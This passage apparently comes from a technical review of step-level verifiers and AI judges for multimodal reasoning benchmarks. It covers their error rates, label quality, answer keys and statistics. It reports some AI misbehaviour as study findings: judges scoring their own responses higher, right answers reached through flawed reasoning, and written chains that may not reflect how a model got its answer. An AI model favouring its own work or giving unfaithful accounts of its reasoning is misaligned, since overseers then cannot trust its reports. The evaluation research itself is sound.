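At GPT-5.1's average sensitivity, a response that scored 9 with its image would still score about 7.5 with a black one. GPT-5.1 and o3 are strong models, so general ability doesn't guarantee that a judge checks the image. Lee, Park and Im suggest that differences in training are responsible. Extended reasoning usually helped. For example, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's sensitivity to a black image from 0.54 to 0.68. This gives some support to verifiers such as *VRPRM* (2025) that write out their reasoning before marking a step.

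Because a judge forced to give a number cannot report that the image is missing, Lee, Park and Im let three judges answer "N/A". The judges chose it in 7 to 26% of cases, and they were even less sensitive to missing inputs in the remaining cases. Telling a judge to inspect the question, the image and the response separately worked a little better, raising the overall reliability score from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini.

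A judge needs a high score in this table to grade reasoning about figures, but a high score doesn't show that it would notice a 4 in place of a 6. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer make the crude error of ignoring the image, but these tests don't show whether they read single values reliably while grading.

Wang, Guan and colleagues ran a removal test on EVPV-PRM, a trained step verifier. The verifier normally receives the image and a list of facts that another model extracted from the image. They removed each of these two inputs in turn.

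| Input, besides the question and steps | Whole test set | MMMU part |
|---|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| Image only | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Extracted facts only | 54.9 | 49.4 |
| Neither | 48.2 | 43.9 |

With neither, the verifier did worse than random guessing. It clearly relies on visual information, and more heavily for the university questions, where it lost 25 points compared with 19 on the whole set. However, some of the loss may occur because a model trained with images can behave strangely when its input has an unfamiliar form.

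In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by turning hidden images a uniform gray. The number, order and size of the images don't change, so the layout of the input stays the same. They then repeat the test with images from other questions in place of the gray ones, to check that the gray itself isn't responsible for the result. They developed the method for models that answer questions, but it would work equally well for verifiers.

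### Checking the figure separately

A verifier that reads "both resistors are 4 Ω" before it processes the figure may be biased toward accepting the claim. Kuang and colleagues try to prevent this by having their verifier, TIM-PRM, send an open question to a second model. For this step, the question would be "What values are printed on the two resistors?" instead of "Are both resistors 4 Ω?" The second model receives the figure but not the solution, and TIM-PRM compares the answer with the step.

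TIM-PRM's macro F1 on VisualProcessBench was 61.7, hardly better than the 61.1 of the untrained model it started from. It was much better at finding the first wrong step, with an F1 of 26.4 compared with 17.2 for the untrained model and 9.9 for VisualPRM. On the MMMU part, however, its F1 for finding the first wrong step was 13.4, below VisualPRM's 16.4. With so few solutions the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the method helps more on university questions. TIM-PRM also used the second model for only 17% of the wrong steps in that part, so most of them got no independent check.

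Kuang and colleagues report that a stronger second model gives better results, but their figures only partly support this. With their smaller verifier, macro F1 rose from 58.6 to 60.7 when the second model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fell to 60.3 at 30 billion.

Wang, Guan and colleagues extract the facts once per question, which costs less than asking about individual steps. The solver lists the visual claims behind its solution, and a program gives each claim a support value p between 0 and 1 according to how well it matches the extracted facts. The reliability of the solution's visual claims, r, is roughly the geometric mean of these values:

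r ≈ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M).

For the misread circuit, suppose the two resistor readings each get 0.05, while the parallel wiring and the 12 V supply each get 1. Then r, the geometric mean of these values, is 0.22, far below the plain average of 0.53, because even one low value pulls a geometric mean down sharply. The method then multiplies the score of every step that uses the figure by a factor that approaches 0 when r is low and 1 when r is high. With a factor of 0.06, a step score of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 shrinks to 0.05. The score of the step that reads the supply voltage correctly shrinks by the same factor, because the method uses one value of r for the whole solution.

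This multiplication can change which solution ranks highest, but it can't change a step's mark from "+" to "-", because Wang, Guan and colleagues set their verifier's cut-off at zero and a positive score times a positive factor is still positive. The improvement in step marks must therefore come from the list of facts, which the judge also receives.

The list of facts helps when it is correct. Adding the method raised Qwen3-VL-235B's macro F1 as a judge from 58.5 to 65.5. The fact extractor was trained on that model's output, so the gain probably didn't come from the extractor being better at reading figures. The model may read a figure better when reading is its only task. But when Wang, Guan and colleagues scrambled the facts, EVPV-PRM scored 59.8, lower than the 62.1 it reached with no facts. If the extractor also reads 4 Ω twice, the list will support the misreading.

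Figures in university-level questions seem harder for the extractor. For five of the six judges, the method helped less on the MMMU part than on the whole test set, and it made two of them worse there. The extractor learned from geometry diagrams and tables, so a wider range of training figures might fix this.

### Correct methods that the reference lacks

A grader that matches steps to a single reference can mark down a correct solution that takes a different approach. Experts found a second solution for 72 (25%) of the 283 graduate-level problems in STEPSTEM, the problem set from *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*. The share was 32% in physics, 31% in engineering, 12% in chemistry and 3% in mathematics. The mathematics figure is surprisingly low, since mathematicians are known for finding several proofs of the same result. The overall 25% is best read as a minimum, because the experts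 kept only solutions that differed substantially and may have searched less in some subjects.

How much it matters that a verifier grades against a single reference solution depends on how often models use a different valid method. If a quarter of problems have a second method and a third of correct solutions to those problems use it, the verifier will wrongly give low scores to about 8% of correct solutions. That could easily exceed the share of solutions that are flawed, in which case most low scores would go to correct solutions.

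Using several reference solutions, as STEPSTEM does, works only when the experts have thought of the method the model uses. A judge that is given the reference as background and told to accept any valid method doesn't need a complete list, but it must know enough to recognize when an unfamiliar method is valid. A practical compromise is to have a person review solutions that reach the right answer but match the references poorly. If many of them are sound, the set needs more references.

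### Mistakes in the labels and the answer keys

A verifier's accuracy score is reliable only if the human labels are right. For VisualProcessBench, Wang and colleagues hired people with at least a university degree, in unspecified subjects. Annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, which was sensible because a degree in economics doesn't qualify someone to check a circuit derivation. But this may have removed the hardest questions, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many were dropped or from which subjects. If the skipped questions were also hard for verifiers, the scores on the MMMU part are too high.

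STEPSTEM has a similar gap. The eight experts who built it dropped problems if they couldn't agree on them or couldn't write a solution with checkable steps. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but they don't show how a verifier handles disputed material.

People also miss visual mistakes. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), Pang, Ye and colleagues showed ten people image descriptions that each contained an error. When the descriptions came from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open-weight model, the participants noticed the error 70% of the time. The images showed everyday scenes, and the descriptions got details wrong, such as the type of hat. An expert looking for one value in a circuit diagram should do better, but a non-expert looking at a tissue sample might well do worse.

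Newer solvers may make this even harder. Pang and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Its error rate fell by 58% on questions whose errors people spot easily, but by only 36% on questions whose errors people tend to miss. A larger share of the remaining errors are therefore the kind that annotators overlook. If a verifier caught an error that the annotators had missed, it would be scored as a false alarm.

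Answer keys contain mistakes too. Cho and colleagues audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public test sets. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each answered the questions without the images and then with them, compared their answers with the key, and gave a verdict on each question. A person settled disagreements. They found that 6.0% of the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable and 2.1% had a wrong key or a scoring fault.

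Two people who rechecked 1,000 questions agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time, so the rates are approximate. The rates may also differ for sets such as BMMR-Eval that test other skills. Even a 2% rate of wrong answer keys matters when models are strong. Suppose a model matches the key on 9,000 of 10,000 questions, and the key is wrong on 200. If the model solves those 200 correctly, they make up a fifth of its 1,000 apparent failures. A verifier given a reference solution built on the wrong key will then look for mistakes in sound reasoning.

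The audit covered questions and answers but not worked solutions, for which there is less evidence. Kuang and colleagues found that some of VisualPRM's apparent mistakes were due to wrong labels or wrong reference answers. They excluded these cases from their count but did not report how many there were. That number would have helped show how far to trust VisualProcessBench.

Expert labels would be expensive for a training set but affordable for a test set. If a specialist earns $50 an hour and needs three minutes per step, each label costs $2.50, about 50 times what Wang and colleagues paid. Relabeling all 26,950 steps of VisualProcessBench would cost about $67,000. The MMMU part has about 2,500 steps, so having two specialists mark each one would cost about $12,500. That would be worth the cost because it would show how often the original annotators were wrong and how often specialists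 disagree.

### Judges from the same family as the solver

Ai and colleagues suggest that InternVL judges were more accurate on InternVL solutions because models trained in similar ways reason in similar styles, which makes the solutions easier to follow. But they measured accuracy as the share of steps a judge labels correctly, and by that measure a lenient judge scores higher on any solver that makes fewer mistakes. Accuracy could therefore vary between families even if the judge is equally good at finding errors in each. Comparing the share of wrong steps that each judge flags in each family's solutions would separate the two explanations.

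Verifiers may also err because they favor their own reasoning. Lee, Park and Im report that judges tended to score their own responses higher than those of other models. Those scores were for whole responses, but a judge with the same tendency would probably pass more of its own wrong steps.

PRMBench-V offers some evidence against a large effect from a model judging its own work. GPT-4o wrote the solutions and planted the errors, yet as a judge it ranked behind two Gemini models and slightly behind three open-weight ones. However, planted errors may be a poor test because GPT-4o was asked to make them. The greater danger is a mistake that the model makes unprompted and then repeats as a judge.

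A second judge from another model family helps only if it misses different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 40% of misread figures, both will miss the same misreading 16% of the time if their misses are independent, but 40% of the time if they fail on the same figures. An evaluator can measure the overlap by planting misreadings for a sample of figures and counting how many both judges pass. If both pass nearly as many as either judge passes alone, adding a fact extractor or a person will help more than adding a second judge.

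## What step grading finds that answer accuracy hides

Of two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, one may reason soundly almost every time while the other reaches a fifth of its right answers through a misread figure or a false formula. Most readers want a process-based verifier to measure the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Few researchers have measured this share, and a raw count of flagged reasoning chains can be far from the truth because the verifier makes mistakes too.

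### From flagged chains to flawed ones

The flagged chains include some sound ones as well as flawed ones. The correction from the validation procedure removes the expected false alarms and allows for the flawed chains that the verifier misses:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The table shows the true rate when the verifier flags 30% of right-answer chains.

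| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 0.70 | True rate if sensitivity is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38% | 29% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

With a sensitivity of 0.70, the true rate is 27% if specificity is 0.85 but only 11% if it is 0.75. At a specificity of 0.70, false alarms alone would produce all the flags.

A specificity of 0.75 is not especially pessimistic, because the formula uses the specificity for whole chains and false alarms add up across steps. If its mistakes are independent, a verifier that passes 97% of sound steps passes only 74% of sound ten-step chains. An evaluator who mistakenly put 0.97 into the formula, with a sensitivity of 0.70, would report that 40% of the chains are flawed when the correct estimate is 9%.

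The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If an evaluator measures a specificity of 0.75 on 200 sound chains, the margin of error is about six points either way. That alone widens the estimate of 11% to a range of 0 to 22%. A published rate of flawed chains therefore means little without the verifier's error rates on right-answer chains and the number of chains used to measure them.

### Measured rates

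The most direct measurement comes from text-only models. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 reasoning chains from three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions on school science (ARC), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia that requires combining several facts (HotpotQA). Language models scored each step, and a chain counted as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. The table gives the share of right answers with flawed chains.

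| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct only because two mistakes cancel out. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

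The rates depend heavily on the cut-off. A four-step chain with one step that scores 0 and three that score 1 averages 0.75 and counts as flawed. A five-step chain with one such step averages exactly 0.8 and counts as sound. Suppose every step has a 15% chance of scoring 0 and otherwise scores 1. Then 48% of four-step chains would count as flawed, but only 16% of five-step chains. Advani suggests that Qwen's rate is highest because it writes longer chains, which have more room for errors. But averaging over more steps also dilutes each error, so length is a doubtful explanation.

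The paper also leaves unclear how the judges worked. The main text describes three judges that gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1, but the supplement names different judges and includes a prompt for judging only whether a supplied context fully supports the step. A judge following that prompt would reject a true statement if the context omitted it. This could help explain the very high rates on HotpotQA, where a model can correctly state a fact that isn't in the supporting sentences.

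Another result suggests the judges' scores depend partly on style. Advani trained a small neural network to predict which chains the judges would call flawed, using a numerical summary of the text's meaning and features such as its length. The network reached a macro F1 of 0.86. It has about 300,000 parameters and almost certainly can't check arithmetic or facts, so it must have relied on what flawed chains tend to look like. This shortcut could work well on average but miss the unusual flawed chains that a verifier is supposed to catch.

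The correction can't be applied to these rates because Advani measured how well the judges agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.657), not with people. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.90, the 58% average across models and tasks would correspond to a true rate of 47% if the judges' specificity was 0.70 and 21% if it was 0.50. The finding would be entirely false only if the judges flagged 58% of sound chains. So the problem is probably real in these models, but "50 to 69%" is too precise. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

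For multimodal models, the evidence is thinner. Tie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-Reason*, a set of 1,083 hard questions with images originally named MMMR, conclude that models often give right answers with flawed reasoning. Of the reasoning errors they found in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.5% were inconsistencies, 20.5% overthinking, 18.5% irrelevant content and 16.2% repetition. These are shares of all the errors, from responses with right and wrong answers alike, so they don't measure how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. More than half of the errors are also overthinking, irrelevant content or repetition, which can occur in a chain without a false step.

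Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning steps in emotion-recognition responses. When the prediction was right, GPT-4o marked about 94% of the steps correct. Each response had five to six steps, so at most roughly a third of the right predictions came with a step that GPT-4o marked wrong. However, GPT-4o was given the correct label, which may have made its grading too lenient.

No comparable figure exists for university-level questions with images. Xi and colleagues publish step scores from BMMR-Verifier that combine responses with right and wrong answers, and splitting the scores by final answer would take little extra work. Human-labeled sets such as VisualProcessBench could give a better estimate, because anyone with the solutions, the step labels and the answer key can count the solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step.

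### Differences between models and subjects

Xi and colleagues used BMMR-Verifier to compare models by the quality of their reasoning steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's step scores cluster near the top of the range, while those of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open-weight model, are more concentrated near the bottom. Gemini also has higher answer accuracy, at 44.16% versus 19.13%, so the step scores add little to what accuracy already shows in this comparison.

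Models got lower step scores in natural science and engineering than in social science and health. Xi and colleagues suggest that technical subjects demand longer and stricter reasoning. But 17 of their 24 models answered natural-science questions more accurately than social-science ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer accuracy, for example, was 50.95% in natural science and 36.51% in social science.

There are two plausible reasons why a subject could have higher step scores but lower answer accuracy than another. A response about social policy may contain several true statements and then pick the wrong option, whereas one algebra mistake can spoil every later line of a physics solution. Alternatively, BMMR-Verifier may be more lenient on claims it can't check by calculation. Human labels broken down by subject would show which explanation is right.

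Xi and colleagues report that LLaVA-OneVision-72B's step scores in information and communication technologies were among the best of any model, and they take this as a sign of its strength in the subject. But it answered only 11.46% of those questions correctly, the lowest share among the six models of its size. The other five scored between 22% and 42%. A model could reason well and keep failing at the last step, but a gap this wide between step scores and accuracy seems more likely to come from a verifier error.

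The reversal is even clearer on CRYSTAL, which compares each step with a list of reference steps. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini (58.0% versus 55.6%) but had a lower Match F1 (0.612 versus 0.773). Barrios and Jin take this as evidence that accuracy and reasoning quality diverge.

The number of steps explains nearly all of the difference in Match F1. GPT-5 wrote an average of 5.29 steps per question and GPT-5-mini wrote 7.57, while the references average 11.6. If every step had matched a reference step, a solution of average length would have scored 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for GPT-5-mini. The actual scores are within two points of these, so Match F1 doesn't indicate whether GPT-5 reasoned worse.

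The same is true of two other reversals that Barrios and Jin report.

| Pair | Higher accuracy | Higher Match F1 | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | 8B | 32B | 32B |
| InternVL3.5-2B and 4B | 4B | 2B | 2B |

The paper also reports that 19 of the 20 models "cherry-pick", meaning their precision is higher than their recall. This difference also depends on length, because both measures count the same matches. For any question with at least one match, precision is higher than recall exactly when the model writes fewer steps than the reference contains. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the only model that wrote more steps on average than the references.

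Barrios and Jin's finding about the order of steps is also weaker than it looks. GPT-5-mini kept 56% of its matched steps in the reference order, which they describe as disordered reasoning. But randomly shuffling seven matched steps would still keep 50% of them in order on average, because the measure counts the longest sequence of steps that follows the reference order. A model that can answer more than half of these questions is unlikely to arrange its steps almost at random. More likely, many steps were matched to the wrong reference steps, or the references list facts that could come in any order.

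Tie and colleagues had GPT-4o score reasoning from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the question, its relevance to the answer and its consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was most consistent on questions about computer code, at 9.30, but only 21.28% of its answers to them were right, less than the 25.53% expected from random guessing. On questions about space and time, 51% of its answers were right, but its consistency was lower, at 8.97. A consistent argument can start from a false premise, so a high consistency score doesn't show that the reasoning is correct.

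Another test paired GPT-4 Vision, which described the image, with DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model that solved the problem. The pair was slightly more accurate than Claude on four of the six types of question, but GPT-4o gave it a lower overall score on all six. The pair's reasoning was roughly four to seven times as long as Claude's. A user who has to read the reasoning might therefore prefer Claude, although the lower scores don't show that the pair made more mistakes.

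### Sound reasoning without a finished answer

Answer-only grading can also give too little credit. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B on the Korean question set KMMMU: Instruct, which answers fairly directly, and Thinking, which was trained to reason at length first. They examined questions that Instruct got right and Thinking got wrong, 25 each from mathematics, engineering and natural science.

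In 18 of the 25 mathematics cases, the Thinking version's reasoning was not obviously worse. It had often found a plausible or partly correct route to the answer but stopped before giving a complete answer. An answer-only grader scores this the same as a solution that was wrong from the first line. The two failures need different remedies, since a model that stops too early may only need more room to write or a clearer instruction to finish.

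The 72% covers only a narrow group of questions, chosen because the Thinking version had done unexpectedly badly on them, so it is not the share of all wrong mathematics answers that have good reasoning behind them. Overall, the Thinking version answered 49.93% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 43.91% for the other version. Tie and colleagues found a similar fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 7.1% of answer errors came from long reasoning that never committed to an answer.

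In the engineering and natural-science cases, by contrast, the Thinking version more often settled too early on the wrong kind of device, curve or physical situation, then built a consistent solution on that mistake. Grading the steps can show where the reasoning first went wrong.

Reading the steps can also separate a knowledge error from a misread image. In another KMMMU case, Qwen3-VL-235B read a table of vehicle regulations correctly but gave the wrong answer. Korean law defines a "small vehicle" by engine size and a "passenger vehicle" by number of seats, and the model treated the two as the same category. It lacked the legal definitions, so better image processing wouldn't have helped.

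When a question asked for several results, the Instruct version often solved the problem correctly but reported only some of the results. Lee and colleagues found that the Thinking version was better at giving every part of the answer. Some of the accuracy gained from longer reasoning may therefore come from following the question's format more carefully.

### Do step scores add anything to accuracy?

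If step scores rise and fall with answer accuracy, it is fair to question whether they are worth paying for. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* reports a strong association between the two on STEPSTEM, its set of graduate-level problems, and treats this as evidence that the scores are valid. Barrios and Jin call accuracy and reasoning quality "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated, and give this as a reason to measure both.

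Accuracy and step-level scores are more closely related than the descriptions suggest. Across the 20 models tested on CRYSTAL, the correlation between accuracy and Match F1 is 0.68. On STEPSTEM, the correlation between accuracy and the judge's score for covering the reference's key points in text is 0.95 across 11 models. But four of those models answered fewer than 5% of the problems correctly, and almost any measure of ability would separate them from the rest. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.71.

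STEPSTEM's main score, a fused score that combines text and images, has a correlation with accuracy close to zero across the same 11 models. Models that can't draw get no credit for visual steps, and the most accurate models are among them. The benchmark can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which of its scores a reader uses.

On STEPSTEM, the judge's score tracks accuracy best, though it can depend partly on the final answer. Qwen3-VL-235B's responses covered 86% of the key points when its answer was right and 51% when it was wrong. Its local score for matching individual steps differed by only about eight points between the two cases.

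Match F1 can differ from accuracy simply because it depends so much on length. In one example from Barrios and Jin, Gemma3-12B reads a chart of national savings and has to count the years above the average. It puts the average at 9.5% instead of 6.294%, misreads one year as 13.5% instead of 5.633%, and gives the wrong answer, but its Match F1 is 0.857.

An eight-step solution without mistakes could not have a precision above 0.75, because the reference has only six steps and each can match only once. The precision of 0.75 therefore doesn't reveal the two mistakes, although Barrios and Jin argue that it does because two of the eight steps didn't match.

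In the second example, Qwen3-VL-32B calculates the shaded areas of three squares and correctly concludes that they are equal. All six of its steps match, but the reference has 31, so its Match F1 is 0.324. Barrios and Jin treat the missing steps, such as proofs that triangles are congruent, as a failure that the correct answer hides. A teacher would probably accept the shorter calculation. If scores like these make reasoning look unrelated to accuracy, it is at least partly because of how the steps are scored.

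Step scores and accuracy also diverge when the same model is trained with different rewards. Barrios and Jin trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with rewards only for format and correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.85% to 44.30%, while its Match F1, the step score, fell from 0.480 to 0.429. Two versions trained with step rewards both reached a Match F1 of 0.633, but one answered 41.40% of the questions correctly and the other 47.52%. These results show that the step score measures something other than accuracy, but not that it measures sound reasoning, because a score based on spelling would also differ from accuracy.

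Step scores add information when the final answer is wrong. In one STEPSTEM problem about two rotating masses, Qwen3.5-122B identified the right physical setting and followed part of a valid solution, but lost one component of the final vector. Answer-only grading gives that response the same zero as a refusal. The best models answer only 38% of the benchmark's problems correctly, so most responses are wrong, and partial credit can distinguish many of them.

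The sceptic's objection needs a different kind of test for right answers, because even a very strong correlation across models doesn't show whether low step scores identify the answers that were lucky. An evaluator could collect right answers, note which ones the verifier flagged, change a value in each figure, and ask the question again. The model should fail the changed questions much more often in the flagged group than in the unflagged group. If it fails equally often in both, the step scores add nothing useful about right answers. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes this test, although it requires no human step labels.

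### Whether the written chain shows how the model got its answer

A verifier can grade only the reasoning a model writes down, which may differ from how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model recalls the answer to the resistor question and then writes a sound derivation, the derivation is no evidence that the model can read a circuit.

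Sometimes a response's reasoning contradicts its correct answer. Barrios and Jin show an example in which LLaVA-v1.6-7B has to find the smallest of three game consoles. It correctly picks the middle one but writes that this console is larger than the others. A process-based verifier would flag that step, and the contradiction is also good evidence that the written reasoning didn't determine the answer.

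Xi and colleagues ran a broader test on BMMR-Eval, prompting models to answer directly without a chain of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy when told to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.15% | 48.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.16% | 33.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.22% | 29.71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 34.09% | 33.84% |
| InternVL3-78B | 33.76% | 23.59% |
| GPT-4o | 25.11% | 7.05% |
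| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.57% | 15.47% |

Writing out the steps raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B by 8 to 11 points, so the steps probably helped them reach some of their answers. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B got nearly four-fifths as many answers right without writing any steps. On many questions, it may have been able to reach the answer before writing the first step. If so, the steps could be an explanation added to an answer it already had.

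The small differences for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and may have used hidden reasoning before giving its direct answer. The Qwen model may have written out steps despite the instruction to answer directly. GPT-4o's 7.05% is suspiciously low. About half of the questions are multiple choice, so guessing among four options would score about 13% overall, which suggests that the program failed to extract many of GPT-4o's direct answers.

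Models also differ in which parts of an image they weight most heavily when they process words about it. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested this with 1,000 images in which they had marked the regions showing features such as objects, colors, textures and actions. They gave 26 open-weight models the images with accurate captions and recorded each model's attention, the weights that control how much each part of the image influences the processing of a word. For a word such as "belt", they checked whether the most heavily weighted spot was on the belt.

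The best model, InternVL3.5-38B, passed this check 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. In the other 61% of cases, its strongest attention was somewhere else even though the caption was true. The model passed more often for objects (46.6%) than for textures, materials and shapes (22.8%). Extra training on locating things in images barely helped. One method raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 34.6% to 35.0%.

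The models were reading captions supplied by Chen and colleagues, not solving problems, so these figures don't measure how often flawed chains reach right answers. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what a model uses. Within a model, the matches are best in the middle and later layers and much worse near the end. By the time a model processes the word, it may already have moved the information from the belt into other parts of its network.

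Some evidence suggests that the measure captures something real. Across 16 models, those whose attention better matched the marked regions also tended to do better on tests for claims that an image doesn't support, with a correlation of 0.70. This is consistent with models making fewer things up when they attend to the right evidence, but more capable models may simply do better at both.

A more direct test is to change the chain and check whether the answer changes. An evaluator could replace "the resistors are 6 Ω and 3 Ω" with "the resistors are 12 Ω and 4 Ω" and let the model continue from there. Those values give a combined resistance of 3 Ω and a current of 4 A. A model that relies on its written steps should answer 4 A or correct the false reading. If it answers 6 A without mentioning the change, it got the answer some other way, and grading its steps can't show how.
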